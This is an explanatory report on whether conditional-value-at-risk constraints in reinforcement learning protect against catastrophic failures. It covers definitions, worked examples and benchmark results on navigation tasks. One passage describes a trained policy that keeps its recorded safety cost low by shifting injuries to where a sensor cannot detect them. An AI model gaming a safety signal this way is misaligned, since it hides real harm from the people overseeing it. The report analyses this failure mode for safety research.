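# Whether tail-risk constraints address catastrophic failures of learned AI systems

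## Average cost, worst-case cost and the case for constraining the tail

A tail-risk constraint is a safety requirement that limits the average cost of a trained AI system's worst runs. It uses a measure from finance, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Researchers brought CVaR into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the usual safety constraint limits only the average cost over all runs, which can stay low even when a few runs go very badly. Many of them present the tail constraint as protection against catastrophe, but that depends on several assumptions about how designers measure cost, which runs they sample and what training does to the system.

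### Learning with a cost budget

A *policy* is the rule a trained system uses to choose its action or words in each situation. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a robot's trip across a room or a language model's response to one prompt. During an episode, the system collects *reward*, a number that designers define to be higher when the system does the task well. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, E[R].

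Designers could put danger into the same number by subtracting points for each collision, but they would then have to fix in advance how much task performance a collision is worth. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argued that it is often more convenient to specify constraints separately. They gave the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble a new product, where some behaviours could damage the plant or harm people nearby. A second signal, the *cost*, then carries the safety information. Its total over an episode is C, the designers choose a *budget* d, and the training problem becomes:

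maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The maximum is over policies, and both expectations are over the episodes that a policy produces. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Some versions have several costs, each with its own budget, and some give less weight to costs later in the episode.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses simulated navigation tasks in which a robot moves among hazards for up to 1,000 steps. Each kind of violation adds 1 to the cost at every step where it occurs, and the budget for the whole episode is 25.

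The constraint E[C] ≤ d limits the mean cost but not how cost is distributed across episodes. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) describes a policy that incurs no cost in 95% of its episodes and a cost of L in the rest. It meets the constraint whenever 0.05L ≤ d, so if d = 25, L can be as high as 500. More generally, if costs are never negative, the average cost in the worst fraction α of episodes can be as high as d/α, because those episodes can account for the entire mean. With d = 25, that limit is 250 for the worst tenth of episodes and 2,500 for the worst hundredth.

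A common training method does not correct this. It penalizes cost and raises the penalty when the measured mean exceeds the budget. Tetteh and Fleming point out that two policies with the same mean produce the same change in the penalty, even if their costs are distributed very differently across episodes.

The gap also appears in trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and found that the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget in mean cost, so the mean alone would have been enough to identify them. But on one task, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues had introduced had a mean cost of 19, which was within the budget, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

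### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two quantities describe the upper tail of the cost distribution. Both depend on a *risk level* α, the fraction of worst episodes considered. An α of 0.1 means the worst tenth, and a smaller α means a more extreme tail.

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the cost that separates the worst α of episodes from the others. Formally it is the smallest z for which the probability of C ≤ z is at least 1 − α. *Conditional value at risk* is the average cost within that worst fraction. If q(u) is the cost at quantile u, so that q(0.9) is the cost that 90% of episodes do not exceed, then:

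CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

A tail constraint replaces E[C] ≤ d with CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. At α = 1, CVaR_α(C) is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the largest cost the policy can incur, so changing α moves the constraint from average-case to worst-case.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a second form, which is much easier to optimise:

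CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)₊] / α }

Here (C − η)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds η, or zero if it does not. Raising η by one small unit from a low value increases the first term by one unit and reduces the second by the fraction of episodes still above η, divided by α. The total therefore falls as long as more than α of the episodes lie above η, and stops falling at the value at risk (VaR). At that point the expression equals the VaR plus the average excess over it among the worst α of episodes. This is the average cost of those episodes, so the two forms agree. The minimization does not require knowing the VaR beforehand, and the expectation can be estimated from sampled episodes.

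Value at risk (VaR) is appealing as a constraint because it bounds the probability that cost exceeds a limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues for it where a system cannot be deployed without a bound on the probability of a costly catastrophic failure. But VaR is hard to optimise from samples, and it does not measure how far costs go beyond the threshold. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, note that the largest losses can grow a great deal without changing VaR. CVaR does rise when those losses grow. Since VaR never exceeds CVaR at the same risk level, a policy that keeps its CVaR within the budget also keeps its VaR within it.

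Many papers write 1 − α where this report writes α, so readers need to check which convention a paper uses. Tetteh and Fleming use 0.1 for the worst tenth. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses values close to one for the extreme tail, and Hou and colleagues use 0.95 for the worst 5%. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses both conventions within a page.

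### One thousand episodes

Suppose a policy runs for 1,000 episodes. It incurs no cost in 900 episodes, a cost of 20 in 95 episodes, and a cost of 400 in the remaining 5. The budget is 25.

| Quantity | Episodes in the average | Value | Budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | all 1,000 | 3.9 | passes |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | worst 100: 95 at 20, 5 at 400 | 39 | fails |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | worst 10: 5 at 20, 5 at 400 | 210 | fails |
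| CVaR at α = 0.005 | worst 5: all at 400 | 400 | fails |

The policy passes easily on average but fails at all three risk levels. The minimisation form gives the same figures. For α = 0.01 and η = 20, only the five worst episodes exceed η, each by 380, so the expected excess is 1.9. Dividing by 0.01 gives 190, and adding η gives 210. Other choices of η give larger values, such as 390 at η = 0 and 250 at η = 100.

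In the row for α = 0.01, the VaR is 20 and 95 episodes tie at that cost. The CVaR calculation includes only five of them, just enough to fill the worst hundredth. Sarykalin and colleagues define CVaR for this general case as a weighted average of the VaR and the mean of the costs beyond it, here half of 20 plus half of 400, or 210. Many descriptions call CVaR the average of all costs at or above the VaR, which is right for continuous distributions but wrong when many episodes tie. Here that average is 39, and averaging only the costs above 20 gives 400.

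If the five worst episodes each have a cost of 4,000 instead of 400, the VaR at α = 0.01 is still 20, and the mean rises to 21.9, which is still within the limit. The CVaR at the same level rises from 210 to 2,010. This sensitivity to the size of rare losses is the main technical reason to prefer a CVaR constraint when those losses matter most.

### Catastrophes and costly episodes

Papers on tail constraints readily describe large costs as catastrophes. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes CVaR as a measure for preventing rare, catastrophic events in safety-critical applications. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) criticizes expected-cost constraints, arguing that averaging masks rare but catastrophic failures. McCarthy and colleagues say risk-averse methods are meant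 to reduce the likelihood of rare and catastrophic violations caused by the environment's inherent randomness. In this usage, a catastrophe is an unlucky episode with a very high recorded cost.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe more strictly in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), as an event so terrible that no one would accept its happening even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. A judge reviews the full record of an episode and marks it catastrophic if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in circumstances it could fairly be expected to handle. One such episode in real use counts as immediate failure. Christiano describes a learning method by two numbers, the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if no such failure occurs, and extra reward does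 not make up for a failure.

A budget, by contrast, allows bad episodes as long as enough milder ones offset them. A tail constraint still allows this offsetting, but only within the worst α fraction of episodes. The two ways of thinking have coexisted for years. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) starts from the position that some errors are unacceptable and that robots working with people should never injure them. Yet it proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration, and the standard form of that formalism bounds only expected cost.

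A single episode can also have a high cost without being catastrophic, or be catastrophic at a low cost. The navigation tasks count cost step by step, so a robot that stays in a hazard zone for 400 steps collects a cost of 400, even if it does nothing irreversible. A fatal collision that lasts one step could add as little as 1. Whether the high-cost episodes are the catastrophic ones depends on how the designers defined the cost. In the 1,000-episode example, suppose the five episodes with a cost of 400 are catastrophes, such as injuries to a bystander, and the 95 with a cost of 20 are scrapes against furniture.

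### The argument for the tail constraint

The argument that a tail constraint addresses catastrophic failure has five premises. Below, C is the recorded cost and H is the actual harm, which designers care about whether or not any signal records it.

1. The trained policy meets the constraint: CVaR_α(C) ≤ d.
2. The cost records the harm: episodes with catastrophic H have a high C.
3. The sampled episodes contain the failures that the policy would commit in use.
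4. The risk level reaches those failures: α is small enough that they would push the average of the worst episodes over the budget.
5. Optimisation does not widen the gap between C and H.

*Conclusion:* the policy, once in use, does not cause catastrophes, or causes them no more often than its designers have agreed to accept.

The conclusion needs its hedge because a limit on an average can cap how often catastrophes happen but cannot by itself meet Christiano's standard that they never happen.

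Most of the technical work on tail constraints concerns the first premise. The papers by Hou, Keswani, McCarthy, Tetteh and their co-authors all take a cost function as given and address how to train a policy whose recorded tail cost is acceptable, or whether one can be found that still does its task. This question matters because adding a constraint to the training problem does not guarantee that training will satisfy it. But even a complete answer would not settle the other four premises.

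If the cost signal in the example misses the injuries, perhaps because the contact sensor does not cover the side where bystanders stand, the five catastrophes are recorded as zero. The worst hundred episodes then average 19 and the worst ten average 20. Because no recorded cost exceeds 20, the policy passes at every risk level, and making α smaller cannot help. Designers either specify the signal themselves or train a model to produce it, and it can be quite remote from injury. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, it combines the size of the robot's actions with a spike whenever the magnitude of its sensor readings exceeds 15, a deliberately artificial stress test. Christiano raises a harder version of the problem for powerful systems, whose catastrophic actions may look harmless to a human judge.

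The sampling premise can fail even when the cost signal is perfect. If injuries happen only on wet floors and every training floor is dry, the record shows no injuries, just as it does with the blind sensor. Small samples can also miss rare catastrophes by chance. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated each trained policy on 100 episodes, a reasonable number for estimating the worst tenth. But the example policy, which causes a catastrophe in one episode out of 200, would get through 100 episodes without one about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

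The example policy fails at α = 0.1 because the scrapes push its CVaR over the budget. The five catastrophes alone contribute 2,000 to the total cost of the worst hundred episodes, or 20 per episode, which is within the budget. If a designer retrains the policy until each scrape costs 5 instead of 20, the CVaR falls to 24.75 and the policy passes with all five injuries still in it. At α = 0.01, the same retrained policy scores 202.5 and correctly fails. However, the result then depends on only ten episodes in a thousand, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin identify this scarcity of tail observations as the central obstacle to estimating extreme risk.

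The last premise is that the other assumptions still hold after training. Designers may check a cost signal against an existing policy's behaviour and find that it tracks harm well, then train a new policy to keep that signal low while earning as much reward as possible. The new policy can lower C by injuring fewer people or by moving the injuries to the side that the sensor does not cover, and the training problem favours whichever reduces reward less. If the policy learns to move the injuries, the earlier check no longer applies to the policy that the designers are about to deploy, and the recorded tail improves while the harm stays the same or grows.

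## What a satisfied tail constraint guarantees

Suppose that the recorded cost C equals the actual harm H, that episodes in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training, and that the policy satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d exactly. Training may well not produce such a policy, but these assumptions isolate the question of how often a system that meets the constraint can still cause a catastrophe.

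### From the tail average to probabilities

The constraint limits how often an episode goes over budget. A policy that keeps its CVaR within the budget also keeps its value at risk (VaR) there, and at most a fraction α of episodes cost more than the VaR. Therefore:

P(C > d) ≤ α

*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) points out that the inequality needs no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution. With α = 0.1 and d = 25, at most one episode in ten has a cost above 25, but this bound does not limit how far above 25 the costs of those episodes can be.

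To bound the probability of a severe episode, let L be a cost above d, let p be the probability that an episode costs L or more, and assume that costs are never negative.

1. p must be smaller than α. Otherwise every episode in the worst α would cost at least L, and their average would exceed d.
2. All the episodes that cost L or more therefore lie inside the worst α, where they make up a share p/α.
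3. The remaining episodes in the tail cost at least zero, so the tail average is at least pL/α.
4. The constraint requires pL/α ≤ d, which gives:

P(C ≥ L) ≤ αd/L

An expected-cost constraint gives a weaker bound of the same kind. Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of large values using only the mean, gives P(C ≥ L) ≤ d/L. The tail constraint's bound is tighter by a factor of 1/α, which is 10 at α = 0.1. Both bounds are inversely proportional to L, so the constraints only require a catastrophe a hundred times as severe to be a hundred times as rare.

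Step 3 fails if costs can be negative, for example because the designers give credit for especially careful behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe costs 10,000 and happens once in 1,000 episodes. If all other episodes cost zero, the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, and the policy exceeds a budget of 25. If the other episodes each earn a credit of 200, the CVaR is −98 and the policy passes. Multiplying every cost and credit by 1,000 raises the cost of the catastrophe to ten million but lowers the CVaR to −98,000. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, trace this to the way expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, scales in proportion to the size of the outcomes, which allows gains to offset a loss of any size. They show that the problem disappears when outcomes can only be losses, which is a good reason to keep safety costs at zero or above.

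### Risk-neutrality inside the tail

Consider the simplest kind of rare catastrophe. It costs L, it happens with a probability p smaller than α, and every other episode costs nothing. The worst α of episodes then consists of all the catastrophes and some harmless episodes, so:

CVaR_α(C) = pL/α

The constraint becomes pL ≤ αd. Since pL is the expected cost, the tail constraint here is equivalent to an expected-cost constraint with the smaller budget αd. This holds whenever at most a fraction α of episodes have any cost. For a system that fails rarely and is otherwise harmless, a designer using α = 0.1 could therefore replace the CVaR constraint with an expected-cost constraint that has one tenth of the budget.

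CVaR is risk-neutral inside the tail. It ignores the size of costs below the VaR, but above it every unit of cost counts equally, so one failure with a cost of 10,000 counts as much toward the constraint's limit as ten failures with a cost of 1,000 each.

With α = 0.1 and d = 25, the permitted expected cost is 2.5. If a catastrophe has cost L = 10,000, its highest permitted probability p is 0.00025, or about 250 catastrophes in a million episodes. The table gives the equivalent figures for other values of L.

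| Cost of one catastrophe | Permitted per million episodes, mean cost ≤ 25 | Permitted per million episodes, CVaR at α = 0.1 ≤ 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| 25 or less | no limit | no limit |

These are maximums, and milder failures count toward the same limit. If all the other episodes in the worst tenth cost 20 each, the constraint allows only about 50 catastrophes that cost 10,000 each.

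The lower rows matter because many cost scales have a maximum. If the designers' scale stops at 100, every catastrophe counts as 100, and the permitted p is 0.025, or one episode in forty. The constraint now permits the same injury a hundred times as often. In the last row, the catastrophe's assigned cost is within the budget, so a policy could cause one in every episode and still satisfy the constraint. This row covers a fatal collision that lasts one step and adds 1 to a cost counted at each step.

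A cost that records only whether a failure occurred is the extreme case of a capped scale. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on robot motion planning, shows that constraining the CVaR of such a cost only lowers the permitted probability of failure. If failure costs 1, α is 0.1 and the budget is 0.1, the policy may fail in at most 1% of episodes, which is the same limit that an expected-cost budget of 0.01 would set.

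The choice among the definitions of CVaR compared in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) also matters here, because most episodes tie at zero cost. With L = 10,000 and p = 0.00025, a program that averages all costs at or above the VaR would report 2.5 instead of 25. That figure is the mean over all episodes, so designers who used this definition would unknowingly be constraining expected cost.

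The same case shows how loose the bound P(C > d) ≤ α can be. The policy is exactly at its limit, yet only 0.025% of its episodes exceed the budget, while the bound allows 10%. The buffered probability, described in *Monotone Sharpe ratios and related measures of investment performance* (2018), accounts for the difference. It is the tail fraction at which the CVaR equals a given threshold. For a threshold of 25 it is 0.1 here, 400 times the true probability of exceeding 25. The tail constraint is equivalent to requiring the buffered probability to stay within α, so it controls a mixture of frequency and size.

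### Catastrophes without a finite price

The bound αd/L requires a finite value for L. Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event that no one would accept even once, and under that definition there is arguably no such value. If L is set to infinity, which seems the natural way to express this, the CVaR is infinite whenever p is above zero. A policy that fails once in a trillion episodes then gets the same score as one that fails every other episode, and both violate the constraint. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, warn that CVaR-based approximations may become vacuous when costs can be infinite with positive probability.

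This is close to the normal situation for language models. A language model generates text by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) observe that safety training can make the probability of a harmful answer extremely small, but rarely exactly zero. In one example, they sampled the same model on the same prompt at two randomness settings and saw no harmful answers at the lower setting and four at the higher one.

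Searching for harmful responses can prove that the probability of harm is above zero. The probability of a particular response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found gives a lower bound on the true probability of harm, even if the search is incomplete. If the designers have assigned an infinite loss to harm, a single harmful response, even an extremely unlikely one, is enough to make the CVaR infinite.

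Any finite loss L assigned to a catastrophe, on the other hand, allows catastrophes at some frequency. Designers who will accept one catastrophe in a billion episodes can set L to 2.5 billion, with α = 0.1 and d = 25 as before. It may be more honest to choose the frequency first and calculate L from it, because it is not obvious that L = 10,000 allows 250 catastrophes per million episodes.

The cost distribution can also have an infinite mean even though every cost is finite. Suppose that an episode costs 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the mean, so the mean is infinite, and so is the CVaR at any α. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) have to exclude such distributions to estimate CVaR. The VaR remains finite, so a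 limit on the probability of exceeding some threshold still makes sense. An infinite mean is impossible in a simulated task that adds a bounded cost at each of 1,000 steps, but it can happen with harms that spread, where each further doubling of the damage is only about half as likely. Capping the cost makes the CVaR finite again, but treats everything above the cap as equally bad.

### Many episodes

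A small probability of catastrophe per episode can become a large one for a widely used system. If episodes are independent and each has the permitted probability p = 0.00025, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 22% after 1,000 episodes and 92% after 10,000. After a million episodes, at least one catastrophe is nearly certain, and the expected number is 250.

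Keeping the chance of even one catastrophe in a million episodes below 1% would require a p of about one in a hundred million. With α and d unchanged, the designers would have to assign a catastrophe a loss of about 250 million. If failures cluster, for example because every copy of a system shares one flaw, the chance of seeing none is higher, but the expected number is still 250 and they happen together.

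Designers could instead treat the whole deployment as one episode and constrain the tail of its total cost. With L = 10,000, the chance of any catastrophe during the deployment would then be at most αd/L = 0.00025. This guarantee is much stronger, but each observation is now an entire deployment, and nobody can collect many of those before releasing a system.

### Limiting the probability of failure directly

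A stricter constraint directly limits the probability that the system fails, P(failure) ≤ ε, with ε very small. It doesn't require assigning a number to how bad a catastrophe is, and milder failures don't count toward the limit. Its drawback is that it treats all the failures it counts alike, however severe.

At the same fraction α, the tail constraint is stricter than a direct limit on probability. A policy with CVaR_α(C) ≤ d always has P(C > d) ≤ α, but the reverse need not hold. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that replacing a probability limit with a CVaR constraint is often overly conservative in practice. Deo and Murthy measured the difference in a problem of supplying goods to distribution centres. The CVaR solution allocated about 1.12 times as much as the probability limit required when demand was light-tailed (very high demand was fairly unlikely), and 1.93 times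 as much when it was heavy-tailed. For catastrophes, a direct limit becomes the stricter of the two when ε is below αd/L, which is 0.00025 in the running example.

The cost of reducing ε depends on the shape of the tail. Deo and Murthy consider an electricity distributor that wants to halve its chance of a shortage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and they derive how quickly the cost of such improvements grows. In the simplest version, there is one uncertain demand and cost is proportional to capacity. The distributor then needs about 10% more capacity if the probability of high demand falls exponentially, and 26% more if it falls as the inverse cube of demand. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million doubles the required capacity in the exponential case and multiplies it by ten in the inverse-cube case. No finite capacity reduces the probability of a shortage to zero in either case.

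Learned policies can give up much more reward to satisfy a constraint. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* trained simulated agents with the requirement that they exceed a cost limit in no more than 2% of episodes. On a task where a four-legged robot runs as fast as it can on a limited battery, an unconstrained policy earned a reward of 1,321 and broke the limit in 69% of episodes. The constrained policy earned 81 and broke the limit in 0.2%. In a small grid world with icy tiles, the reward fell less, from 1.0 to 0.67.

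Only part of this loss comes from the 2% limit. The method guards against the worst distribution with the same mean and variance, so its violation rate is often well below the permitted rate. On the grid world, a CVaR-constrained method averaged 2.0% violations and kept a reward of 0.93. The robot's task also makes the conflict unusually direct, because the constraint limits the energy it needs to run.

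### Requiring every episode to be safe

A stricter rule requires C ≤ d almost surely, meaning with probability one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, describe this as much stronger than a constraint on the average or on CVaR. Their method tracks the remaining budget and gives it to the policy as an input, so the policy can take fewer risks as the budget runs down. Once the budget is gone, the task cost becomes infinite, so any policy with a finite expected task cost must stay within the budget with probability one.

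On a simulated pendulum, every evaluated episode stayed within budget. In harder navigation tasks, a few episodes still exceeded it, and average task performance fell because the policy put safety first in some episodes. Sootla and colleagues also tried a CVaR constraint with α = 0.01 to approximate the requirement that every episode stay within budget. It was fairly competitive on the navigation tasks but failed on a robot-arm task, and they concluded that such approximations can still leave a significant number of outliers.

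Sootla and colleagues replaced the infinite penalty for violations with a finite one because a computer cannot train on infinite values. On a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 produced more outliers, which they attribute to numerical problems.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models. The system leaves the model's weights unchanged and guides its choice of words with a small learned critic and a record of the remaining safety budget. The theorem guarantees safety with a probability approaching one for a policy that solves the constrained problem, but the working system relies on the learned critic and a limited search. The measured rate of safe responses was 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training,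 and 91.04% on Alpaca-7B, which had not.

*Assured RL* (2020) enforces the rule another way, by discarding any action with a non-zero probability of leading to damage, now or later. This works well if a safe action is always available, such as stopping a machine that is harmless at rest. It cannot work for a car in traffic, where driving on, braking and pulling over all carry some probability of a collision, so the method would discard every action.

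### Whether a trade-off is avoidable

Defenders of the tail constraint can reply that this last difficulty is general. Any system that acts in an uncertain world has some chance of causing serious harm, so a rule that accepts no such chance either forbids the system to act or fails to distinguish better policies from worse ones. Herdegen and colleagues say that for banks and insurers, a rule rejecting every position with any possibility of loss is "too stringent", because guaranteed solvency would mean prohibitive fees and premiums, and customers are better off accepting some risk of default. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, argue similarly that worst-case training can produce overly pessimistic policies, and they adopt CVaR as a relaxation.

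Ying and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the average reward of the best constrained policy. If no episode's reward can exceed M, and the best unconstrained policy averages J, then the best constrained policy averages at least M − (M − J)/α, where α is the tail fraction. For M = 100, J = 95 and α = 0.1, it averages at least 50. But they constrain the tail of the reward itself, so a policy that meets the constraint is already doing reasonably well at its task. The bound does not hold when safety is measured separately from reward, because the only policy that meets the constraint may then be one in which the robot never moves.

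The reply is right that designers must accept some finite rate of failure, but this does not establish that the rate implied by a particular α, d and L is sensible. With a capped cost, that rate can be as high as one episode in forty. Designers can also require a catastrophe ten times as bad to be more than ten times as rare, for example by constraining C²/25 instead of C. A cost of 25 would still count as 25, but a cost of 10,000 would count as four million, so its permitted frequency would fall from 250 per million episodes to fewer than one.

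Part of the reply also does not apply to Christiano's standard, because his judge looks for a catastrophically bad decision and not just a terrible outcome. A careful driver may be unable to avoid every fatal accident but can reasonably be expected never to race through a residential street. The need to tolerate some accidents is therefore no reason to tolerate that decision, however rarely it occurs. The tail constraint cannot separate the two cases, because it treats an unavoidable collision the same as a reckless one that does equal harm.

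## Whether a trained policy can meet the constraint

The guarantees in the previous section apply only to a policy that satisfies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d. Training may not produce one, either because no policy can meet the constraint and still do its task, or because such a policy exists but training doesn't find it.

McCarthy and colleagues used a small maze that isolates the second difficulty, because it is built so that a good policy exists. An agent can reach its goal by a long path, which always costs 4, or by a short path, which costs 2 if it is unguarded and 20 if a guard is present. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7. That is within the budget of 5, but the worst 5% of its episodes all cost 20, so a tail constraint at α = 0.05 rules it out. An established tail-constrained algorithm, worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), learned the long path in only 60% of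 training runs, and in 30% when the guard was rarer. Agents that failed could get stuck and take neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to cautious exploration, in which the agent overestimates the cost of the long path and so rarely tries it. Their own method, ORAC, steers exploration towards actions whose value is still uncertain. It learned the long path in 100% of runs, and in 80% when the guard was rarer.

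### What training measures

Measuring a policy's CVaR requires many complete episodes with the policy held fixed. Training keeps changing the policy, so most methods rely on substitutes. One is a *critic*, a learned model that predicts future cost from the current situation and action. In tail-constrained methods, the critic often predicts a distribution of costs, and training penalises an action by the average of the highest predicted costs. Another substitute is the total cost of recent training episodes, which many methods use to adjust a *multiplier*, the weight of the cost penalty relative to reward. Tetteh and Fleming stress that neither substitute is interchangeable with the CVaR of complete episodes after training.

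Discounting accounts for part of the difference. Critics usually multiply a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, often with γ = 0.99, which gives a violation 100 steps ahead a weight of about 0.37. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a formula for converting a budget into discounted terms when violations occur at a steady rate. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, which becomes 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5. The conversion fails when violations cluster. Measured from the start of the episode, 25 consecutive violations have a discounted cost of 22.2 if they come first and about 0.001 if they come last. The critic also predicts costs from later steps, so late violations still affect training, but its predictions do not add up to the episode total that the budget limits.

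A critic's prediction also covers only future costs. Two robots in the same place get the same prediction even if one has already accumulated a cost of 24 and the other none, although the first is much more likely to end up in the worst tenth of episodes. The policy with the best whole-episode CVaR may therefore have to depend on the episode's history. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) reviews this difficulty.

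Using one risk level throughout the episode introduces another error. Suppose one episode in ten enters a dangerous room, where the cost is 100 half the time and zero otherwise, and all other episodes cost nothing. The worst tenth of episodes are the ones that enter the room, and their average cost is 50. A critic that averages only the worst tenth of outcomes from inside the room predicts 100. It should average all outcomes there (α = 1), because every episode that reaches the room is already in the tail. Some methods adjust α from step to step, but Godbout and Durand show that the adjustments at different steps can be inconsistent. The calculated tail value is then better than the true one, so the policy looks safer than it is.

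The critic can also be inaccurate. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's predicted quantiles have a root-mean-square error of δ, the error in its CVaR is at most δ/√α. For δ = 5, this bound is 15.8 at α = 0.1 and 50 at α = 0.01. Designers could subtract the bound from the budget if the budget is larger. Keswani and colleagues did not, because calculating δ requires the true cost distribution and they judged from the training loss that the error was small.

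McCarthy and colleagues found that whether a policy meets the constraint can depend on the estimator. They trained WCSAC with a budget of 10 for the worst half of episodes. With a version of WCSAC's original estimator, the worst half averaged 14.3 on one navigation task and 25.8 on another. With an estimator based on Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula and the same budget, the averages were 9.0 and 13.0.

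Using recent episodes avoids prediction error, but they come from a policy that is still changing and exploring at random. In one run by Tetteh and Fleming that adjusted the multiplier during training, a simulated four-legged robot earned a reward of 2,715 about two-thirds of the way through. The final policy, tested without random exploration, scored −628. Its tail cost was only 6.1, which met the constraint, but the policy was useless for the task.

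### Standard algorithms on navigation tasks

In a study released in October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming measured the quantity that a tail constraint limits. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout, and averaged the cost of the ten worst. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulations. On PointGoal1, where a simple robot drives to a goal among fixed hazards, they tested all five expected-cost algorithms against the budget of 25. The three with "Lagrangian" in their names adjust a multiplier during training, while FOCOPS and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) build the budget into each policy update.

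| Algorithm on PointGoal1 | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

The policies with high reward exceed the budget even in ordinary episodes. For SAC-Lagrangian, the worst tenth contributes 11.6 to the mean of 48, so the other 90 episodes average about 40. CPO, the only algorithm within budget on average, exceeds it mainly in its worst episodes. The worst tenth contributes 13.9 to its mean of 19, and the other episodes average less than 6. However, CPO earned only about a ninth of the reward that the best algorithms did.

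Tetteh and Fleming tested some of the same algorithms on two harder tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1. The worst tenth averaged between 246 and 455, and reward never exceeded 11.1. The figure of 455, which is 18.2 times the budget, comes from a single training run that earned no reward.

### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Large tails are not very surprising in algorithms that constrain only the mean. Tetteh and Fleming therefore tried four families of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

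- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A learned model predicts whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, training pursues reward where the model predicts that the robot can stay safe and minimises predicted violations elsewhere.
- **Budget as an input (4 runs).** These runs follow the method of Sootla and colleagues, with a penalty in place of the reward once the budget is overspent.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The tail of the last ten training episodes sets the multiplier. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of ten episodes is just the single worst one. Some runs used the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation instead.
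- **Tail critic (9 runs).** A critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, and training penalises each action by the average of the highest ones.

All four families failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero, but cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and often rose. On PointButton1 it stayed between 200 and 420. Each configuration had only one training run, and the full 100-episode test covered only 17 policies on PointGoal1, including one unconstrained policy for reference. None of them met the tail constraint.

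Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that penalizing cost also discourages the task. This explains the lost reward more easily than the remaining tail. The hazards on PointGoal1 do not move, so a robot that started outside them and stayed still would collect no cost. A policy with no reward and a tail above 130 is worse than doing nothing. An overly cautious robot may sometimes enter a hazard and stay there. In the navigation policies that Tetteh and Fleming traced step by step, the highest-cost episodes did accumulate violations over long stretches. In that case, the failure is at least partly one of training, because a policy that meets the constraint exists, even if it is useless.

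### Locomotion tasks

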